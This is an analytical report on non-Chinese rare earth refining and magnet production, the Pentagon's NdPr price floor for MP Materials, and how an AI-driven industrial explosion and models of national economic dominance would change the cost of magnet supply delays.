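MP Materials and Lynas do most of the light rare earth refining outside China. MP Materials (2026) reported that Mountain Pass produced 2,599 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. It made another 2,775 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026. For part of the third quarter it produced over 450 tonnes a month, a rate of 5,400 tonnes a year, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). Output could grow this fast because MP had already built the refinery and was learning to run it.

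MP still mines much more than it refines. Its 2025 concentrate contained 50,692 tonnes of rare earth oxides. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) gives NdPr's share of the oxides at Mountain Pass as about 15.7%. At that share, the concentrate held roughly 8,000 tonnes of NdPr, three times what MP refined. MP sold part of this concentrate to China until July 2025, when it stopped under its deal with the Pentagon.

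Record prices raised Lynas's revenue by 55% in the latest quarter, but its sales volumes fell by 17.7% (International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026)). Lynas is looking for new mine supply and wants to set up a magnet processing plant in the United States (Smith's *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (2026)).

At one point in 2026, NdPr was cheaper outside China than in China, where it sold for about $107 a kilogram. Benchmark's *Ex-China NdPr prices slip below $110/kg price floor as oversupply builds* attributes this to producers that avoid selling to China because they fear it would damage their reputations, and so compete for the few buyers elsewhere. More magnet plants would give them more buyers. For light rare earths, the shortage of magnet capacity is now a bigger problem than the shortage of refineries.

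### Heavy rare earths

Lynas began separating small amounts of dysprosium and terbium in 2025. That October it announced a larger heavy rare earth plant in Malaysia, expected to cost about A$180 million, and by July 2026 the expansion had gone over budget (Gao (2026), in *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*).

MP Materials (2025) planned to start up its heavy rare earth circuits in mid-2026. By November the first were running, and the company expected to produce dysprosium and terbium at commercial scale by the end of the year. Samarium and gadolinium should follow in the first half of 2028. Griffin reports that the company's chief operating officer warned that the effects of even minor disruptions in such circuits can last several weeks.

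MP also lacks ore rich in dysprosium, which makes up only 0.03% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass. Kannan and colleagues calculate that the mine would yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year even after a planned expansion, while the world bought 2,700 tonnes in 2024. MP intends to make up its shortfall with other companies' ore and recycled material.

In April 2022, Iluka decided to build a refinery for light and heavy rare earths at Eneabba, Western Australia, with a large government loan. It planned to start production in 2025, but the refinery was 65% complete in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026). Iluka also reported its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium, presumably made at another plant.

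Brazil has some of the most promising heavy rare earth ore outside Asia. Serra Verde began commercial production from ion-adsorption clay there in 2024 and aims to produce about 5,000 tonnes of mixed oxides a year. It first sold to Chinese refiners because hardly anyone else could separate the heavy elements. In 2025 the US government's development bank approved a $465 million loan to improve the mine. Lynas has agreed to buy Meteoric Resources, which is developing another Brazilian clay deposit, for A$968 million in shares (Lazenby (2026), in *Lynas shares sink on A$968M Meteoric deal*). These mines will reduce dependence on China only if refineries outside China can process their output.

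### Magnets

Japan makes most of the sintered magnets produced outside China. In 2024 it made up to about 15,000 of the roughly 18,000 tonnes. The main Japanese producers are Shin-Etsu Chemical, Proterial and TDK. Vacuumschmelze (VAC) has long made magnets in Germany, and South Korea has a few smaller producers. Most of the large new projects are in the United States.

| Company and plant | Latest known step | Planned capacity, tonnes a year |
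|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, Independence (Texas) | Magnets qualified, first sales due by the end of 2026 | 1,000, later 3,000 |
| VAC, South Carolina | Opened in November 2025 | 2,000 |
| Noveon Magnetics, Texas | In production | 2,000 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Opened in September 2025 | 2,000, later 5,000 |
| USA Rare Earth, Oklahoma | First line planned for 2026 | At least 4,800 |
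| MP Materials, 10X (Texas) | Under construction, start-up due in late 2028 | 7,000 |
| JS Link (South Korea), Georgia | Announced in 2025 | 3,000 |
| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | Announced in November 2025 | 10,000 |

The American plants in the table have a combined planned capacity of over 31,000 tonnes, about twice the 16,000 tonnes the country needed in 2020, counting magnets inside imported goods. But the lines that MP, VAC and Noveon had equipped by the end of 2025 could make only about 5,000 tonnes, and new lines usually run well below capacity at first.

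### Gallium, germanium and graphite

Gallium should be the easiest of these materials to replace, because companies can add a recovery circuit to an existing alumina refinery. Alcoa plans to produce 100 tonnes a year in Western Australia, with backing from the Australian, Japanese and American governments. Metlen plans to produce 50 tonnes in Greece, Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation plan up to 40 tonnes in Quebec, and Korea Zinc plans about 15 tonnes in South Korea. Together these projects could produce about 205 tonnes a year, more than China's net exports of 159 tonnes in 2022. None was producing commercially at the end of 2025, and most aim to start between late 2026 and 2028. Chip makers would still need very pure metal, and the IEA warns that only one or two companies supply specialised equipment for making it.

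Teck in Canada and Umicore in Belgium already refine germanium. Korea Zinc plans to produce about 10 tonnes of germanium a year from 2028, and in December 2025 it announced a smelter in Tennessee that would recover germanium and gallium from 2029.

A finished graphite plant can go a long time without customers. The Australian company Syrah began making anode material in Louisiana in February 2024, at a plant designed to produce 11,250 tonnes a year, enough for about 11 gigawatt-hours of batteries. In July 2025 Tesla, its main prospective customer, alleged that Syrah had failed to supply samples that met its specification. Syrah disputed this, and the companies repeatedly extended the deadline for settling the dispute.

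### What the planned projects add up to

The IEA expects existing and announced projects outside China to mine just over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035. Planned refining comes to less than 40,000 tonnes, and metal, alloy and magnet projects could use only about 18,000 tonnes, or a third of the mined amount. That would be enough to make some 60,000 tonnes of magnets with 30% rare earth content, over three times what countries outside China make today.

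The agency expects demand outside China to grow by 50% by 2035 under today's policies. To meet that demand, countries outside China would need about twice the mining capacity, four times the refining capacity and six times the magnet capacity that existing sites and their planned expansions would provide. Even if every announced new project succeeded, supply would fall short, and announced projects often fail or run late.

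The IEA estimates that closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over ten years, with nearly half going to refining and about a third to magnets. That averages $6 billion a year, almost as much as the $6.4 billion the world spends annually on rare earth oxides. Slightly higher prices for cars and machines could cover this, but a refiner that sells only oxides could not afford it. Investors are therefore unlikely to provide the money unless governments or large customers share the risk.

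New plants also cost more than Chinese ones. The IEA reports that refineries outside the leading producing countries cost 20% to over 150% more to build and 50% more to run. Smaller plants, more expensive chemicals and energy, and stricter environmental rules all contribute to the difference.

### Why the plants take so long

Much of the equipment for refineries and magnet plants comes from China. Refiners need tanks for separation and electrolysis cells for making metal, while magnet makers need strip casters for the alloy and presses that align the powder. The IEA says there are often very few suppliers outside China, and delivery can take several years. Only one company outside China makes equipment for grain-boundary diffusion, the process that reduces a magnet's need for dysprosium, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. MP and USA Rare Earth, which have been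 on China's control list since June 2026, would find it especially hard to buy Chinese machines.

A company with the right machines still has to learn how to use them. Refiners outside China lack data on how the elements divide between the two liquids at each step, and few have experience in leaching clays. Magnet makers need to know how powder size, oxygen and furnace temperature affect the finished product, and they learn much of this by trial and error. Experience probably explains much of the difference in construction times. VAC, which has made magnets for decades, opened its American plant about two years after choosing the site. Neo, which already made magnetic powders and bonded magnets, opened its Estonian plant a little over two years after breaking ground. MP, which had never made magnets, took almost four years from its first announcement to its first magnets on commercial equipment.

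Permits also make build times uncertain, especially for refineries, because many hard-rock ores contain thorium and uranium. These become more concentrated in the waste, and countries have different rules for handling it. Lynas had trouble with a waste-water permit for its planned heavy rare earth refinery in Seadrift, Texas. Magnet plants avoid most of this problem because they start with refined oxide or metal.

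Refineries also have to handle low-value by-products. At Mountain Pass, more than 80% of the rare earths are lanthanum and cerium, so each tonne of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) comes with over five tonnes of material that is hard to sell.

Sulphuric acid, which refiners use to break down ore, became scarce in 2026 because of events in the Middle East and a later Chinese export control, according to the IEA. Most other chemicals are easier to find than machinery, though they often cost more outside China.

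Financing is slow because lenders want a long-term sales contract before they fund a plant, but customers want to test the product before they sign one. A new company may have to spend years and tens of millions of dollars on a pilot plant before it can satisfy either.

### One magnet plant from decision to qualified output

MP's Independence plant in Fort Worth shows how the delays add up:

| Date | Step |
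|---|---|
| December 2021 | MP announces the plant and a supply agreement with General Motors |
| April 2022 | Construction begins |
| Early 2025 | MP delivers its first materials for making magnets and makes trial magnets |
| December 2025 | It makes its first magnets on commercial equipment |
| August 2026 | It is still sending magnets for customer qualification and regulatory testing |
| November 2026 | It reports that its magnets are qualified and plans to ship them to General Motors by the end of the year |
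| Second half of 2027 | It expects larger volumes and a contribution from magnets for Apple |

MP Materials' magnet plant took nearly five years to go from announcement to qualified magnets, even though the company had its own mine, a refinery and a committed customer. Qualification took most of the final year. A car maker has to know that every batch will keep its strength in a hot motor for the life of the car, so it tests samples from the production line. MP Materials (2026) reported $14.4 million in start-up costs for the second quarter, mostly for preparing to make magnets.

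Sales will grow slowly even after qualification. MP's finance chief told investors that customers would first use up their existing magnets and then introduce the new ones in particular car models and factories. If China cut off supplies, customers would have no reason to wait, so this last step would probably go faster.

MP's second plant, 10X, will test how much the company has learned. MP agreed to build it in July 2025 and broke ground in early 2026 (MP Materials, 2026, first-quarter results). If commissioning starts on schedule in late 2028 and qualification takes most of a year, MP will sell the plant's first magnets in 2029, about four years after agreeing to build it. That would be progress, because 10X is seven times as large as the first stage of Independence, but four years is still much longer than any existing stockpile would last.

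Governments could rely on stockpiles for some of the time it takes to build refineries and magnet plants. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed magnet rare earth imports, including finished magnets, would have a net operating cost of around $200 million for all countries outside China.

### How the American price floor works

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to guarantee MP at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. The guarantee took effect on 1 October 2025. It works like a contract for difference, in which one party pays the gap between an agreed price and the market price:

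payment = ($110 − benchmark price) × kilograms covered

For example, Argus, a price-reporting firm, put the Chinese price at about $63 a kilogram when the companies announced the deal. If MP sold 1,000 tonnes at that price, it would receive $63 million from customers and $47 million from the Pentagon, or $110 million in total. At a benchmark price of $100 a kilogram, the Pentagon would pay $10 million.

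The Pentagon's payment depends on an average market price, not on what MP's customers pay. If MP sells at $70 a kilogram when the benchmark is $63, it still receives $47 from the Pentagon, for a total of $117, so it has a reason to bargain for a good price. MP can also sell below the benchmark. For the last quarter of 2026, it expected to sell at about $100 a kilogram and receive roughly $8 from the Pentagon, or $108 in total.

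Accounts differ on what the price floor covers. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* describes a floor for NdPr oxide. Kannan and colleagues say it applies to the NdPr in concentrate, oxide and metal. FAS, an American science policy organisation, says it also covers material MP uses itself. Project Blue's *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner* refers to all volumes sold or stockpiled.

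The company's results support the broader reading. MP Materials defines the covered goods as "NdPr products" that it produced at Mountain Pass and either sold or stockpiled during the quarter. The amounts also show that oxide cannot be the only one:

| Quarter | NdPr oxide made, tonnes | NdPr sold, tonnes | Average sale price per kg | Floor payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 718 | 562 | $62 | $51.0 million |
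| January–March 2026 | 917 | 1,006 | $71 | $42.3 million |
| April–June 2026 | 840 | 1,006 | $94 | $17.6 million |

In the first of these quarters, MP's average price was $48 a kilogram below the floor. If the benchmark was close to that average, the $51.0 million payment would cover about 1,060 tonnes, but MP made only 718 tonnes of oxide. The rest of the tonnage was probably NdPr in stockpiled concentrate. MarketBeat's *MP Materials Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) fits this, reporting that MP's managers did not expect significant further payments for stockpiled concentrate.

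Payments fell by two-thirds in two quarters because the price of NdPr rose, and they could rise again just as quickly if it fell. If the price returned to MP's 2024 average of $51 and MP sold 5,400 tonnes a year, the Pentagon would owe about $319 million a year. The guarantee also depends on political support. MP Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists the deal's funding and possible challenges to it among the company's risks.

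The deal supports the 10X magnet plant separately. The Pentagon has promised that all the plant's magnets will find a buyer for ten years. It has also guaranteed annual earnings, before interest, tax and depreciation, of $140 million at full capacity, or $20 per kilogram of magnets. The guarantee rises by 2% a year, and the Pentagon would pay any shortfall. It would receive the first $30 million of earnings above $140 million and half of anything above $170 million, so if the plant earned $200 million, the Pentagon would get $45 million.

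### Which policies have worked

The MP deal has attracted private money. The Pentagon invested $400 million in shares and warrants and lent the company another $150 million for heavy rare earths. Within weeks, banks had committed $1 billion in loans for 10X, Apple had pledged $500 million, and MP had raised about $750 million by selling shares. MP spent $308 million on plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $59 million a year earlier. Its NdPr output was already growing before the deal, which has contributed less to that growth than to the spending. The magnets from 10X will be the main test of whether the policy works.

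Kannan and colleagues note that a price floor for MP alone may keep out new competitors, because MP can accept a low market price that would ruin them. The United States has since offered Lynas a similar floor, but for a small quantity. In March 2026 the Pentagon set aside about $96 million to buy light and heavy oxides from Lynas over four years, with a minimum of $110 a kilogram for NdPr oxide (*Lynas inks US rare earth oxide supply deal*). That money would buy at most about 870 tonnes of NdPr oxide, less than MP now makes in a quarter.

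That agreement replaced an earlier plan, in which the Pentagon offered Lynas $258 million towards the Seadrift refinery. By 2026 it was uncertain whether Lynas would build the refinery. The Pentagon also gave a grant to Jervois, which suspended operations at its cobalt mine in Idaho when prices fell. A grant lowers the cost of building a plant but doesn't keep it open when prices are low.

Upfront grants raise a refinery's return at a lower cost to the government than price support does. For a typical rare earth refinery outside China, the IEA estimates that price support adds 2.4 percentage points to the annual rate of return and costs the government $18 million a year, while a grant adds 1.3 points and costs $3.5 million a year. Each extra point of return therefore costs about $7.5 million a year through price support and $2.7 million through a grant. But an average return doesn't show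 the risk of a few very bad years, like those after 2011 that ruined Molycorp and nearly ruined Lynas. Price support is worth its higher cost if it keeps a plant open that would otherwise close.

Tariffs would help less. The United States scheduled a 25% tariff on Chinese permanent magnets for January 2026, which adds $15 per kilogram to a magnet that costs $60 per kilogram. At late-2026 prices, the dysprosium in a heat-resistant magnet could cost a manufacturer outside China about $139 more per kilogram of magnet than a Chinese manufacturer. A tariff might help makers of basic magnets, but it cannot make up for a shortage of heavy rare earths. Manufacturers can also avoid the tariff by importing Chinese magnets inside finished motors.

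Allied governments have mostly produced agreements and financing so far. In October 2025 the United States and Australia each promised to invest at least $1 billion in critical minerals within six months, and the United States signed a similar framework with Japan. The most useful agreements connect a project with a customer. Japan's state minerals agency and the trading company Iwatani invested about €110 million in Caremag, a French refinery and recycling plant, in return for a share of its dysprosium and terbium. Japan took a similar approach with Lynas after 2010, but the Caremag investment is aimed at the heavy elements that Japan still lacks. Caremag planned to start production around the end of 2026.

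By 2030, the European Union aims to process 40% of the strategic raw materials it uses. But it does not require car makers to buy European magnets, so they can still choose cheaper Chinese ones. General Motors, by contrast, has signed supply contracts with MP, VAC and Noveon. A contract with a large customer gives a new plant income and a reason to finish qualification.

### How much recycling could add

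Recycling avoids some of the hardest steps in making magnets. In one method, the recycler exposes old magnets to hydrogen, which enters the neodymium-rich layers between the crystal grains and makes the magnets swell and crumble into powder. A magnet maker can press and sinter this powder again without separating the elements or making new metal. Other recyclers dissolve the magnets and separate the elements with solvents, as a refinery does. They still need long rows of tanks, but their material contains no thorium and very little unwanted cerium or lanthanum.

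Old magnets also contain dysprosium and terbium, which makes them especially valuable to a company like MP, whose ore has little of either. MP is building a recycling line at Mountain Pass and expects to deliver magnets made from recycled material to Apple in 2027.

The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050. Recycling can do much less in the next few years because most magnets are still in use. Electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30,100 tonnes of magnets, and if the cars last 15 years, recyclers will not get most of this material until around 2040. Much of the early scrap will be in Europe, which the agency expects to generate half of the world's magnet scrap from wind turbines and a quarter of that from electric cars by 2030.

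Most recycled material today is factory scrap, and most of it is in China because the magnet factories are there. New factories elsewhere will produce their own scrap. If a plant grinds away a fifth of each magnet block, it will produce 2,500 tonnes of scrap for every 10,000 tonnes of finished magnets. Recycling this scrap would let factories make more magnets from the same supply of new metal, but only once the plants are running.

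## Whether a takeoff would magnify or dissolve the delay

A new magnet plant can take four or five years to supply its first customers. In a takeoff, a rival with plenty of magnets could build far more machines in that time, so the same delay would leave the country waiting for the plant further behind. But AI could shorten the delay by helping engineers design plants, motors and materials. China's leverage would grow or shrink depending on which effect was larger.

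### How an industrial explosion would work

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold, with more productive workers, better-run companies and former office workers in manual jobs all contributing.
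- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human labour and build more robots and factories, so growth no longer depends on the number of workers.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, so growth speeds up again.

A magnet shortage would do the most harm in the second stage, because people provide the labour in the first and nobody knows what materials the third would need.

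The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling after full automation would take about one year. One of its methods divides the value of the machines and buildings in American manufacturing by the value the sector adds each year:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2 years

(The note misprints both figures as billions.) It then assumes that better management by AI would shorten this to about a year. The other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The cost of rapidly building new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheaper labour brings it back to about one year. The appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for the first doubling. Growth would then speed up because robots get cheaper as companies make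 more of them.

These estimates leave out resource limits. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a repost of the note, objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a partial answer. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and estimates growth from official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. If robots did all the work, production could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested all its output, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth.

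Binder's technical version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, argues that an economy that needed more dysprosium could mine enough ore to get it and discard the other rare earths, though it would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as it wanted. This is a good argument that geology would not stop an industrial explosion.

The calculation is weaker as an argument about a cut-off, because it ignores trade and treats each industry's output as a single good, so a country in the model never lacks one particular part. Replying to a reader who asked about chips, Binder accepted that a bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector". A magnet bottleneck would be even easier to miss, because the industry is much smaller. The introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, raises the broader objection that the analysis shows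 an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

### Why the same delay costs more

Take two countries with the same number of robots and the same doubling time, T. A cut-off stops one country's growth for D years while the other keeps growing. The second country then has more robots by a factor of:

2^(D/T)

| Delay | Doubling time of 6 years | Doubling time of 2 years | Doubling time of 1 year |
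|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 2 years | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.78 | 5.7 | 32 |

In every column of the table's middle row, the delayed country is two years behind. If robot numbers grow at today's pace, this delay leaves it with 21% fewer robots than its rival, but if they double every year, it has 75% fewer. The proportional gap then stays the same if both countries grow at the same rate, widens if larger economies grow faster, and narrows if the leader runs into its own limits.

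A complete stop is the extreme case. Suppose a two-year shortage only lengthens the delayed country's doubling time from one year to two. Its robots double once while its rival's double twice, so it ends up behind by a factor of two, instead of the factor of four that a complete stop would cause.

AI would cancel the effect if it shortened the delay and the doubling time in the same proportion, because D/T, and therefore the gap, would not change. A five-year delay with a six-year doubling time leaves a country behind by a factor of 1.8. If the number of robots doubled every year instead, the country would have to restore its supply within ten months to keep the gap from growing beyond that.

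### When a country would run out of magnets

Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, estimates that the NdPr refined outside China would be enough for 8.7 million humanoid robots a year. Suppose a group of countries cut off from China makes one million robots a year and doubles its output every year. It reaches this ceiling after:

log2(8.7) ≈ 3.1 years

| Assumption | Robots a year at the ceiling | Years until output reaches it |
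|---|---|---|
| Robots get all the NdPr | 8.7 million | 3.1 |
| Other industries take half | 4.4 million | 2.1 |
| Other industries take 80% | 1.7 million | 0.8 |
| Robots get it all, and refining grows by 25% a year | 24 million | 4.6 |
| Robots get it all, and each needs a third less | 13 million | 3.7 |

Once output reaches the ceiling, the countries can still add robots, but only at a constant rate. Two years later, a rival that had kept doubling its output annually would be making four times as many robots per year.

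Using less magnet material per robot postpones the problem without solving it, so refining has to grow as well. Halving the amount lets robot output double once more on the same supply of material. That gains a year if output doubles yearly, but only six months if it doubles twice a year.

China's robot output would eventually reach a limit too. China refines about 85% of the world's magnet rare earths, enough NdPr for roughly 80 million robots a year if its car makers used none. In this example, its robot output would reach that level after 6.3 years, so its larger refining industry would let output keep doubling for about three extra years.

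The 3.1 years is optimistic for the countries that are cut off. Existing magnet plants outside China could supply magnets for at most 5.7 million robots a year, and output would reach that limit after 2.5 years. The available dysprosium would not cover even the first million robots, so manufacturers would need designs without heavy rare earths from the start. Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years of AGI. On Alden's figures, countries without Chinese magnets would therefore run short early in an industrial explosion.

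### What AI has found so far

AI has greatly sped up the search for new magnetic materials, but the results from 2025 and 2026 are still predictions or research tools.

*Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) describes a typical search. A neural network estimated which combinations of iron, cobalt and zirconium might form stable crystals, and the researchers checked the best candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations. They found nine new stable compounds and 81 that are close to stable. Anisotropy measures how firmly a crystal holds its direction of magnetisation. One variant has a predicted anisotropy of 1.1 megajoules per cubic metre, compared with about 4.9 for the main crystal in NdFeB magnets. The variant is also more than half cobalt, so it would replace neodymium with another scarce metal.

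The US Ames National Laboratory is combining AI with the physics of magnetism to look for magnets without rare earths, according to AZoM's *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026). Bradley (2026), in *This New Scientific Breakthrough Could Lead To Magnets Without Any Rare Earth*, describes the system as a specialised AI to help invent such magnets. It is a tool for finding candidates, not a new magnet. Other researchers have used computers to search for magnets without rare earths (*Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets*, 2025) and for new rare earth alloys (*High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys*, 2026).

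AI agents can now do much of this work themselves. In October 2026 a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proposed two magnetic materials for computer memory, according to Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026). One is a new compound and the other dates from 1999. Both should have no net magnetism, so they may suit memory chips but would be useless in a motor.

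None of these materials has reached production as a motor magnet. The time from discovery to production seems to depend on how easily factories can make the material. NdFeB magnets went into production within about four years of their announcement in 1983. Researchers reported the strong magnetism of iron nitride in the 1970s, but the first company to try to mass-produce iron nitride magnets began building its factory only in 2025. AI might help more by finding a cheap way to make a known material than by predicting many more compounds.

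Existing projects still have multi-year timelines. Piotr Kulik, a co-founder of the magnet company Vulcan Elements, will lead a three-year American project to make stronger magnets with less rare earth material, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Research Project Targets Stronger Magnets With Fewer Rare-Earth Inputs*.

### Which steps AI could shorten

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take physical time |
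|---|---|---|
| New magnet material | Choosing candidates and predicting their properties | Making samples, scaling up production and testing how magnets age |
| New extractant for separation | Designing the molecule | Producing it in bulk and testing it through months of reuse |
| Motor redesign | Simulating magnetic fields, heat and torque | Building prototypes and running endurance tests |
| Refinery or magnet plant | Design, scheduling and process control | Making equipment, building, and stabilising the process |
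| Permits | Writing and reviewing applications | Field surveys, public hearings and court cases |
| Customer qualification | Planning tests and spotting defects | Testing real batches for heat, rust and vibration |

A better extractant could simplify a refinery. Splitting neodymium from praseodymium to 99.9% purity takes at least 34 ideal contacts at a separation factor of 1.5, but only 13 at a factor of 3. A refiner could then build shorter rows of tanks and fill them with less of each liquid. The molecule would also have to be cheap, not dissolve in the water and survive constant contact with acid, which the refiner can confirm only by using it in operation.

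AI could also weaken China's ban on exporting refining and magnet technology by making up for much of the experience that engineers elsewhere lack. A system might simulate hundreds of mixer-settlers and learn from every sensor, but engineers would still need a working plant to supply the data. China's suspended controls on equipment would be harder to overcome, because even with a better design, engineers would still need furnaces and presses.

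Mines take the longest, averaging 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2024, according to S&P Global. Refineries and magnet plants could avoid this delay at first, because mines outside China already produce more NdPr than refineries there can separate.

Factory construction can be much quicker. In the technical version of the growth calculation, Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and thinks that robot crews working around the clock could finish factories in three to six months. Specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive. A determined government might therefore get a magnet plant into production on the following schedule, which is an illustration, not a forecast:

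- one month for design and permits
- nine months for equipment and construction, which overlap
- five months to tune the process
- six months for customers to qualify the magnets

The plant would take 21 months in total, compared with nearly five years for MP Materials' first magnet plant. Even if AI made design and permits instantaneous, it would still take 20 months. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

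With yearly doubling, a country that stops growing for 21 months falls behind by a factor of 3.4. A five-year delay would put it behind by a factor of 32 at that rate, but only 1.8 at today's pace. On these assumptions, a takeoff magnifies the effect of the delay even though AI shortens the delay itself by almost two-thirds.

Growth would be slower at the start of a takeoff. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few robots and makes few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. With a four-year doubling time, a country whose growth stopped for 21 months would fall behind by a factor of only 1.35. If it began building plants at the start of the takeoff, it could have them running before growth became much faster. But its robot makers could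 run short of magnets sooner than the rest of its economy, because robot production would grow fastest.

### Could a leader afford to end trade?

A country far ahead in AI might decide that it could do without Chinese minerals, or without any imports. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a leading country might accept a temporary loss of output from ending trade in return for lasting economic dominance.

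The argument assumes that after AGI, larger economies would grow faster, because they could invest more output in making machines and AI workers. Davidson represents this with:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, an economy of 60 units grows 1.5 times as fast as one of 40. The gap then keeps widening, and the larger economy eventually produces nearly all the world's output.

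Davidson considers four objections:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so a leader with 25% of world output would lose to the other 75%. A leader or its bloc therefore has to start with more than half, which Davidson thinks the United States could reach through AI and already has together with its allies.
- **Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third, but the leader keeps more than half of what remains. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat to negotiate better terms.
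- **Diffusion.** Other countries can copy new technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing, because American AI companies would want to sell their services to factories all over the world.
- **Precedent.** Members of a winning bloc might fear that some of them would later be excluded in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could prevent a split within its own country.

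How long the loss would last depends on the doubling time. An economy that falls to a third of its size needs 1.6 doublings to recover. That takes about nine and a half years if output doubles every six years, 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson's suggestion that the sacrifice might last only a few weeks therefore applies to a late stage of the industrial explosion.

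The recovery also assumes that the economy keeps growing after the initial fall. A magnet shortage could prevent that growth by limiting how many robots a country can make. A country that loses two-thirds of its output but can still double its robots every year soon recovers, while one that loses only 5% but can't make robot motors may fall further behind each year. A leading country would need its own supply of magnets, or motors that worked without them, before it could safely end trade with China.

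By Davidson's argument about diffusion, China has another source of leverage. A country with AI but too few factories and materials gains a great deal from trading with one that has plenty. Beijing could ask for access to AI in return for magnets, as Chinese writers already propose for chips.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing. It follows a leader and a follower through three gaps: in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in the hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, they change as follows:

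change in x = λx × x + β × min(z, h)

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

Here y is the income gap. A negative λ means a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. A positive λx means better AI speeds up further AI research, so a lead in quality tends to grow. The β and ρ terms form a loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI spreads more widely.

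If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the τ term slows the leader down, which helps the follower. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, at a rate set by μ. If it does this fast enough, the hardware shortage becomes a barrier that the poorer follower cannot overcome.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. About a fifth returned to balance, while half produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. These shares depend on the assumed range of inputs and are not probabilities. For example, AI quality feeds its own growth when λx is positive, and Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in 20 of the other runs produced a gap that large.

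The report then tests what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts advanced computing, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have developed.

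| Policy | Does the lead in AI quality feed itself? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The rows marked "No" are based on only about 80 runs. Where denial failed, it still gained some time. At medium strength, the delay averaged 0.9 years if the lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing and 4.9 years if it was not.

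Early action works best because a gap grows faster as it gets larger. A policy that slows the leader by a fixed amount can cancel most of the growth of a small gap but little of the growth of a large one. When a larger lead in AI quality made that lead grow faster, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, more than twice as often as it did at a fivefold gap.

Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, whether or not the lead is self-reinforcing. The results support this less well in the runs where it is not. In those runs, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

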